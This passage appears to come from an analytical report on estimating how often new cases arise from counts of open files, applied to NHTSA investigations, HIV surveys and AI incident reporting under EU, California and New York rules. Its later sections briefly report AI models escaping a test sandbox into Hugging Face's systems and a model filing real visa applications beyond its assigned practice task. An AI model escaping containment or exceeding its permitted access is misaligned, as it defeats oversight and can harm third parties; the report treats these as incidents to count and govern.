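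Adding closures to the change in the open count, as in the constructed register, still gives the correct number of new files. About 54 files close that year, including the 30 from the backlog, and the open count falls by 18, so 36 files are new. The analyst who uses P/μ could make the error worse by updating μ from that year's closures, because the old files would raise the average duration and lower the estimate further.

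### Averages from closed files only

In a young register, the average duration of closed cases is much too short to use as μ, because only the quick cases have had time to close. It is an obvious choice because agencies often publish how long their closed cases took.

Suppose a register receives 10 new files a month, with exponentially distributed durations averaging 12 months. After its first year it would have received 120 files, of which 44 would be closed and 76 open. No closed file could have lasted longer than 12 months, and most would have lasted far less, since a file opened in October could close by the end of December only if it took under three months. The closed files would have lasted an average of 3.4 months. Dividing the 76 open files by 3.4 months gives an estimate of 22 new files a month, 2.2 times the true rate.

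The error shrinks as the register gets older.

| Age of register | Mean duration of closed files | Estimate per month from that mean | Estimate per month from the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4 months | 22 | 6.3 |
| 2 years | 5.7 months | 18 | 8.6 |
| 5 years | 9.1 months | 13 | 9.9 |
| 10 years | 10.7 months | 11 | 10.0 |

The last column is too low in the early years because a new register has no old files yet, as with a new harm in the constructed register. In the first year this partly offsets the error in the mean duration, but the estimate that uses an average from closed files is still more than twice the true rate.

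### Including the files that are still open

An open investigation's current age is a minimum for its total duration. The duration is censored, like those of the fake images that were still on X when researchers stopped watching.

The simplest correction is to divide the total time that all files have been open by the number of closures. In the one-year-old register, the 44 closed files were open for a total of 149 months, and the 76 open files have been open for a total of 380 months so far. Dividing the combined total of about 530 months by 44 gives 12 months, which is the true mean. The precision depends on the number of closures, and with 44 the error from chance is about 30 percent in either direction.

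This correction assumes that a case has the same chance of closing each month, whatever its age. If simple cases close quickly and complicated ones take years, that assumption is wrong and a Kaplan–Meier curve is safer. The curve estimates the share of cases still open at each age. It starts at 100 percent, and at each age when a case closes, it is multiplied by the share of cases observed at that age that stayed open. A case that is still open counts as observed up to its current age, then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve.

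Suppose a register has six files. Three closed after 2, 5 and 9 months, and three are still open after 4, 7 and 12 months.

1. All six files were under observation at 2 months, and one closed, so 5/6 or 83 percent remain open.
2. By 5 months one file has closed and another has dropped out of observation at 4 months. One of the remaining four closes, which lowers the share to 83 × 3/4 = 62.5 percent.
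3. At 9 months two files remain under observation and one closes, so the share falls to about 31 percent.

The mean duration is the area under the curve. The area up to 12 months is 7.9 months, but the curve has not reached zero by then, so the full mean is longer by an unknown amount. The three closed files alone average 5.3 months. The simple correction gives 39/3 = 13 months, but it assumes that files still open at 12 months will close at the same rate as younger ones.

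The unknown part of the curve doesn't matter for a young register. A one-year-old register contains no files older than a year, so its open count equals λ times the area under the curve up to 12 months. In the register with 76 open files, that area is 7.6 months, and 76/7.6 gives the correct rate of 10 new files a month. This calculation corrects for both the short durations and the missing old files.

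The repaired duration is most useful when opening dates are missing, for example when an agency handles similar cases but publishes only how many are open. It also gives a more realistic estimate of how long a new case will take.

### The estimate compared with NHTSA's actual openings

NHTSA's records contain enough dates to test the snapshot estimate. Damavandi and Astvansh found 73 investigations that NHTSA had opened since 2009 and not closed by 31 May 2021. The closed investigations had lasted 320 days on average. Dividing 73 by 320 days gives a snapshot estimate of 83 new investigations a year.

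According to Damavandi and Astvansh, NHTSA opened 34 investigations in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 18 in the first five months of 2021. That is 64 in 29 months, or about 26 a year, so the snapshot estimate was about three times too high.

Some of the error could come from the count of 73. The researchers relied on closing documents from NHTSA's website, and the inspector general found that 7 of 13 preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 lacked at least one document that should have been posted. A few of the 73 may therefore have closed without a posted document. But the count also leaves out any file opened before 2009 that was still open.

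The duration probably accounts for more of the error. The 320-day average covers files that closed over twelve years, and the median time to closure rose during that period. It also leaves out files that were still open. The inspector general's samples suggest that recent files take much longer.

| Average days open | Files opened 2018–2019 | Files opened 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluations | 617 | 296 |
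| Engineering analyses | 1,001 | 307 |
| Petitions | 339 | 175 |
| Recall queries | 488 | none in sample |
| Audit queries | 1,053 | none in sample |
| Files still open | 11 of 27 | 4 of 8 |

These averages appear to count open files only up to the date of the audit, so the full durations must be longer. The report doesn't give the number of open files of each type. If the proportion of preliminary evaluations still open was the same as in the whole 2018–2019 sample, the simple repair multiplies 617 days by 27/16, which gives about 1,040 days. Dividing the 73 open investigations by this duration gives about 26 new ones a year, almost exactly the actual rate.

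The close match is partly luck. The estimate applies the duration of preliminary evaluations to every type of file, and the corrected duration is based on only 16 closures. NHTSA's openings also varied widely, from 65 in 2015 to 28 in 2016 and 12 in 2020, so the agency was not in a steady state. Still, leaving open files out of the duration explains most of the threefold error, and the average for closed files is clearly the wrong duration to use with a count taken in 2021.

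The samples also show how censoring can create a false improvement. The files from 2021 were younger when the auditors looked at them, and half were still open, which can make preliminary evaluations seem twice as fast as before, at 296 days instead of 617. The same correction raises the 2021 average to about 590 days, which is still shorter than 1,040. But that average rests on only four closures, and the auditors chose these eight files by judgment instead of at random, so the figures are compatible with no improvement.

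An official target would be an even worse source for μ. NHTSA aimed to complete preliminary evaluations in 120 days, but it missed its targets in 26 of the 27 investigations in the earlier sample. Dividing an open count by 120 days instead of 617 would make the estimate about five times as high. NHTSA has since relaxed its targets. Its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* now gives eight months for a preliminary evaluation or recall query and 18 months for an engineering analysis. The school bus evaluation was open for nearly 13 months.

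The rate of new investigations in recent years can be counted directly, without the formula. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 5, 10, 14 and 9 new investigations in the four quarters to March 2026, a total of 38. The serial numbers in the agency's public register suggest a similar pace since then. By 19 November 2026, the agency had assigned numbers to 9 preliminary evaluations, 7 engineering analyses, 6 recall queries and 14 petitions for the year. These 36 files cover many kinds of vehicle defect, including alleged faults in car seats, breathalyzer ignition locks and automation. The investigations of Tesla and Waymo alone are too few for a useful snapshot estimate, since even a count of five open files has a chance error of almost 90 percent.

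### A correction for stale files from HIV surveys

Files that stay open for years with little activity cause a problem like one that HIV researchers have already solved. Blood tests such as the BED assay, which researchers used to estimate new infections in Thailand, classify an infection as recent or long-standing. But some people who have had HIV for years still test as recent, so they are counted among recent infections when they should no longer be, just as inactive files are still counted as open cases.

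Even a small share of false recent results can outnumber the true ones. For example, a survey might cover 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 have HIV and the other 8,000 acquire it at a rate of 1.5 percent a year. If people test as recent for an average of 152 days after infection, about 50 will be true recent cases. If 5 percent of those infected more than a year ago also test as recent, they add about 94 more. Counting all 144 as infections from the past 152 days gives an estimated rate of 4.3 percent a year, nearly three times the true rate.

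In 2005, an expert group at UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, advised against using the BED assay to estimate new infections because of errors of this kind. Researchers then proposed several corrections and disagreed about them. McWalter and Welte (2009), in *A comparison of biomarker based incidence estimators*, compared three, including their own. Kassanjee and colleagues (2012), in *A new general biomarker-based incidence estimator*, found there was still no consensus and derived a general formula. Its main addition is an explicit cut-off time, T, after which a "recent" result counts as false.

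Let R be the number of people who test as recent, N₊ the number with HIV and N₋ the number without it. Let Ω be the mean time that people test as recent within the first T after infection, and β the share of people infected longer ago than T who still test as recent. Then

rate = (R − βN₊) / (N₋(Ω − βT)).

The formula comes from adding the two groups who test as recent. The first group is the true recent cases, which number rate × N₋ × Ω. The second group is the older infections that test as recent. About rate × N₋ × T people were infected within the cut-off time, so the rest of the N₊ infections are older, and a share β of those test as recent. Setting the sum of the two groups equal to R and solving for the rate gives the formula. In the example, where T is one year, the rate is (144 − 100) / (8,000 × (0.416 − 0.05)), which is the correct 1.5 percent.

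The same reasoning works for files. Let A be the number of files an agency has ever opened, β the share of files older than T that are still open, and Ω the mean time a file is open during its first T. The rate of new files is then

λ = (P − βA) / (Ω − βT).

Suppose an agency has opened 3 files a month for 100 months, or 300 in all. Files are open for an average of 9 of their first 24 months, and 10 percent of those older than 24 months are still open. About 50 files are therefore open, 27 of them from the last 24 months and 23 older. Dividing 50 by 9 months gives an estimate of 5.6 new files a month, which is 85 percent too high. The correction subtracts 10 percent of all 300 files from the 50 and 10 percent of 24 months from the 9, so the estimate becomes (50 − 30)/(9 − 2.4), or 3.0 a month.

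The estimate is sensitive to β, the share of old files that are still open. If the analyst assumed that β was 15 percent, the estimate would fall to 0.9 a month, and at 20 percent it would be below zero. The agency could measure β by checking how many files are still open in a random sample of those more than two years old. It would have to repeat the check after clearing a backlog, because that would change β.

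HIV researchers need the full formula because they don't know when each person became infected. Someone who knows when each open file was opened can leave out those older than 24 months and divide the remaining 27 by 9 months, which also gives 3 a month. This simpler method would work for NHTSA's files because the agency publishes their opening dates. Leaving out old files is right for estimating how many new ones arise, but any count of current harm should include them because some may concern faults that still put people at risk.

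### Counting crashes as companies report them

NHTSA also has a direct count of new events. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes of vehicles that were using automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Each report covers one crash and gives its date, so the monthly count does not depend on when officials close an investigation. The order applies nationwide, while California requires similar reports only from companies operating there.

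Reports of serious crashes can arrive quickly. A Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, according to the document NHTSA used to open its investigation. A five-day delay hardly affects a monthly count.

The number of reported crashes depends partly on the reporting rules, which changed in June 2025. The amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also exempted crashes of automated cars that caused no more than $1,000 in property damage and met none of the other reporting criteria. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reason it qualified was that a vehicle needed towing. If companies had been reporting 100 crashes a month and 25 of them no longer qualified, the count would fall to 75 with no improvement in safety.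 To compare the periods before and after the change, researchers could count only crashes that killed someone or sent someone to hospital, which companies had to report under both versions.

Late reports can also distort the count. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query because Tesla had filed many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. If a company has 20 reportable crashes a month and files every report four months late, its four latest months appear to have no crashes. In the month it catches up, it files 100 reports, which looks like a fivefold surge to anyone who counts by report date.

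The order covers crashes in which the technology was in use, whether or not it caused them. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving feature was on, but Condon reports that the NTSB concluded he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. It takes an investigation to distinguish such crashes from those that automation caused. NHTSA has opened 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's technology in the past decade, each into a single crash.

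Crash reports also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a collision. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the school bus incidents to software changes that caused cars to classify themselves as blocking a priority vehicle, so they moved when they should have stayed still. None of the incidents in that report involved a collision, so a researcher who counted only crashes would have missed them all, although each could have put a child crossing the road at risk.

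## Serious-incident files under EU, California and New York law

US crash reports are useful because the law requires companies to file them. New rules in the EU, California and New York place a similar requirement on companies that develop advanced AI. If companies comply, officials will have a complete list of the incidents these rules cover, which no news database can offer. In this section, an open case is an incident file that began with a company's first report to an authority and is not yet closed.

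### What companies must report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in employment, education and migration. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later. The article doesn't require a closing report.

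Few files are likely to arise under Article 73 soon, because it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed. This is so whether or not Article 73's own start date has moved. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

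The EU Code of Practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets out three steps for handling a serious-incident file.

1. The company sends an initial report to the EU's AI Office. It has two days from learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.
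2. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks.
3. The company sends a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company's own actions therefore determine when the 60-day period starts. Nobody can undo a death or recall every copy of a stolen model, so a file can close while the harm continues.

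California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
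- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

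New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or has good reason to believe it has. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the act with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

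| | Article 73 | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Dates in the report | not specified | start and end of incident | one incident date | one incident date |
| Closing report | none | within 60 days of resolution | none | none |
| Required public figures | none in the article | none for incidents | yearly summary from 2027 | yearly summary from 2028 |

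Only the Code defines when a file closes. Developers in California and New York may amend their reports but don't have to say when an incident is over. Officials there would need their own rule for closing files before they could count the open ones.

### Few reportable incidents and no filing numbers so far

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The attack injured nobody, and its harm was far from catastrophic. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED says the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, but its fourth definition, on deception, doesn't require any injury. Under the EU Code, a cyberattack of this kind could fall into the five-day category, so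 the same event could produce a file in the EU but not in California.

California's definitions also exclude most of the harms described in earlier sections. Distress among chatbot users, one of the "standing conditions" that Gomez and colleagues describe, usually involves no single incident to report. Even a complete count under this law would therefore be a poor measure of AI harm in general.

California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed yet. The Office of Emergency Services describes its confidential portal in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* but gives no counts there. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026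 and mentioned no incidents in the announcement. The calculations below therefore use invented numbers.

Even the yearly summaries may not show how many incidents occurred. Both states require them to include information about incidents that officials have *reviewed* since the last summary. Suppose developers report 12 incidents a year, and officials review 8 in the first year and 16 in the second. The published figure would double, although the number of reports stayed the same. The laws also don't require a summary to give dates or durations.

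### The dates in one file

The next table follows an invented incident under the Code. A chatbot gives medical advice that seriously harms people's health, so the company has 15 days to send its first report.

| Date | Event | Days since the harm began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | harm begins | 0 |
| 21 March | company learns that its model was involved | 20 |
| 31 March | harm ends | 30 |
| 5 April | initial report | 35 |
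| 3 May | four-week update | 63 |
| 5 May | company resolves the incident | 65 |
| 4 July | final report | 125 |

The harm lasts 30 days. The file is opened only once the harm is over, and it stays open for 90 days, from 5 April to 4 July. Suppose that every incident follows this timetable and the AI Office has four open files. The estimated rate depends on which pair of dates an analyst uses for μ.

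| Duration used | Days | New cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| start to end of harm | 30 | 49 |
| detection to resolution | 45 | 32 |
| start of harm to resolution | 65 | 22 |
| initial to final report | 90 | 16 |
| start of harm to final report | 125 | 12 |

Only the 90-day figure matches a count of files that open with the initial report and close with the final one. Dividing that count by the 30 days that the harm lasts gives three times the true rate. This is the same error as dividing NHTSA's open files by the duration of a defect. An analyst could easily make this error because the Code asks companies for the incident's start and end dates, which look like the obvious source for μ.

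Up to 60 of the 90 days are for writing the final report. If companies sent that report 10 days after resolving an incident, files would be open for 40 days on average, and the number of open files would fall from four to about 1.8. An analyst who still divided that number by 90 days would wrongly conclude that the rate of new cases had fallen.

A file can also cover more than one incident. The Code lets a company add similar incidents to its first report if they occur within the reporting period. Other incidents may have several files, because Article 73 requires a report in each country where an incident occurred, and a company may also have to report to California and New York. Adding up open files across these authorities would count some incidents several times.

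### Incidents that companies detect late

Every deadline depends on when a company discovers an incident. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them.

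The applications don't appear to have injured anyone, so they would not meet the injury requirement in California's law. Anthropic may not have noticed the first ones quickly, since the model was still filing them in August. A reportable incident could also go unnoticed for months. If a company discovered one after 60 days and took the full 15 days allowed to report it, California would receive the report 75 days after the incident, still within the deadline. New York's shorter deadline would reduce this only to 63 days.

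Such delays matter when harms are growing. If incidents double every six months and every report arrives 75 days after the incident, the rate of reports is 25 percent below the current rate of incidents. With immediate detection and the same 15-day deadline, the gap would be 6 percent. Faster detection would therefore do more to keep the count up to date than a shorter legal deadline.

Late detection can also mean that a harm is over before anyone opens a file on it. Hugging Face detected the July attack and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to OpenAI's tests. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A count of attacks in progress would almost certainly have missed it, and a register of files would have included it only after OpenAI traced it.

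The required reports don't have to state when the company discovered the incident. Officials can calculate the total delay from the incident date and the date the report arrived, but they can't tell how much of it was detection time or whether the company met its deadline. Adding the discovery date to the form would solve this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues more generally that California needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

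### Estimates from a handful of files

Serious incidents should be rare, so a register might have only a few open files. If four files are open and files stay open for 90 days on average, the estimate is 4/90 new cases a day, or about 16 a year. This estimate is very uncertain because the number of open files varies by chance, even if the register is in a steady state and the mean duration is known exactly.

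If incidents are independent, the open count has a Poisson distribution. With four files open, the 95 percent range for the long-run average is 1.09 to 10.24 files. The lower limit is the average at which four or more files would be open only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which four or fewer would be open only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both limits by 90 days gives about 4 to 42 new cases a year. The square-root rule that works for 120 open files would give 0 to 32, which is too low at both ends.

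| Open files | Estimated new cases per year | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 to 23 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 to 42 |
| 16 | 65 | 37 to 105 |

An empty register is compatible with as many as 15 new cases a year. Changes in a small count are also weak evidence of a trend. Even if the long-run average stays at four open files, about one snapshot in five will find one or none open, or seven or more.

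The range is even wider if faulty models each produce several files. With four files per model, it runs from less than one new case a year to about 90.

A young register also has too few closed files to estimate μ well. If the first five files have all closed, after 90 days on average, and durations are exponential, the true mean could be anywhere from about 44 to 277 days. With four files open, the estimate would then range from 5 to 33 new cases a year, before allowing for chance in the open count.

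### New rules, thresholds and models

These registers are unlikely to reach a steady state in their first years. New York's will start empty in January 2027, so its early counts of open cases will be too low, for the same reason as the constructed register's.

Lawmakers may also change the definition of a case. In November 2026 the governor of California presented recommendations to expand incident reporting, after what *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments. Suppose a broader definition doubles reports from 16 to 32 a year, and the additional cases are security breaches that close in 30 days instead of 90. The number of open cases would rise only from 4 to 5.3. An analyst who divided by the old mean of 90 days would estimate about 21 new cases a year, a third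 below the true number of reports. An analyst who used the new mean of 60 days would get 32, but might mistake the change in the law for a doubling of harm.

Thresholds based on computing power can bring companies into a register or leave them out. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A company that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power could fall below California's threshold, and the state's count could then omit its incidents. California must review its definitions every year from 2027.

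Federal rules could also move reports to a federal agency. The White House has told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that officials are designing a process for this. Both state laws let regulators accept compliance with equivalent federal rules instead of the state's rules. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, but California's law doesn't require copies. If half of California's reports moved to a federal agency, the state's count would fall by half with no change in safety.

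A new model can change the incident rate suddenly, but the number of open files adjusts gradually. If a release doubles incidents from 16 to 32 a year and files stay open for exponentially distributed times averaging 90 days, the average open count is only about 6.5 after a quarter. It approaches 8 later, by which time the developer may have repaired or replaced the model.

As with the changed rules for US crash reports, officials could publish a second count limited to incidents and companies that both versions of the rules cover. This would help to separate the effects of rule changes from a trend in harm. Officials could also list the dates on which rules and thresholds changed.

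### Publishing the number of reports received

Officials who hold the files can count the first reports that arrive each quarter. With 16 new cases a year, they would receive an average of four reports a quarter. That count has the same chance error as a snapshot of four open files, but officials can use it without knowing the mean duration or assuming a steady state. If a new model doubles the rate of reports, the next quarter's total also doubles on average.

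Adding quarterly report counts together also narrows the range quickly. A year with 16 reports gives a 95 percent range of 9 to 26 a year, compared with 4 to 42 for four open files. Four quarterly snapshots would contain less information than a year of reports, because some files would appear in more than one snapshot. In a steady state, a count of reports becomes more precise than a single snapshot once the counting period is longer than the mean time a file stays open.

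Counts of reports can also mislead, because incidents from several months may reach officials in one quarter, as with Tesla's late crash reports. Voluntary disclosures also arrive in groups, such as the one covered in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Authorities could publish counts both by the quarter in which reports arrived and by the quarter in which the incidents occurred, and revise the second series as late reports came in. For the Code, they would also need to say how many incidents each file contained.

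Companies may also fail to report. In both states, smaller developers of covered models have the same duty to report as large ones, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties for not reporting. A rising total could therefore reflect better compliance rather than more incidents, and officials would have to check company records to tell which.

### Reasons for secrecy and uses of an open count

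Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislature explains that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. For example, a report could reveal how a model exploited a security flaw that other companies have not yet fixed. The EU Code also protects confidentiality and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies may report earlier and in more detail if they don't expect competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers to read the reports.

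These are good reasons to withhold a file's contents, but weaker ones to withhold a total. Small totals are more likely to expose a company, since a quarterly count of one stolen model could point to a particular developer. Authorities could reduce that risk by combining all types of incident and publishing each total a quarter late. They could also replace counts below five with "fewer than five", though this might hide most of the figures in a small register.

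Until such totals exist, an outsider may learn only how many files are open, for instance if an official tells a legislative hearing that there are four. P/μ then gives a rough estimate of the rate of new cases. But the durations would probably be secret as well, and the Code sets no limit on how long an incident can remain unresolved. If the outsider knew only that files stay open for 60 to 180 days on average, the estimate would be 8 to 24 new cases a year, and allowing for chance would widen that range to between 2 and 62.

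The open count is more useful for showing how much work the authority's staff have, and a count of unresolved incidents shows how many still lack corrective measures. If the authority also publishes the number of reports received, an outsider can rearrange the formula to calculate the mean duration, μ = P/λ. In a steady state, an average of four open files and 16 reports a year would mean files stay open for about three months. If the average rose to eight while the number of reports stayed the same, files would be taking six months to close, and the public could ask whether companies were taking longer to resolve incidents or only to write their final reports.
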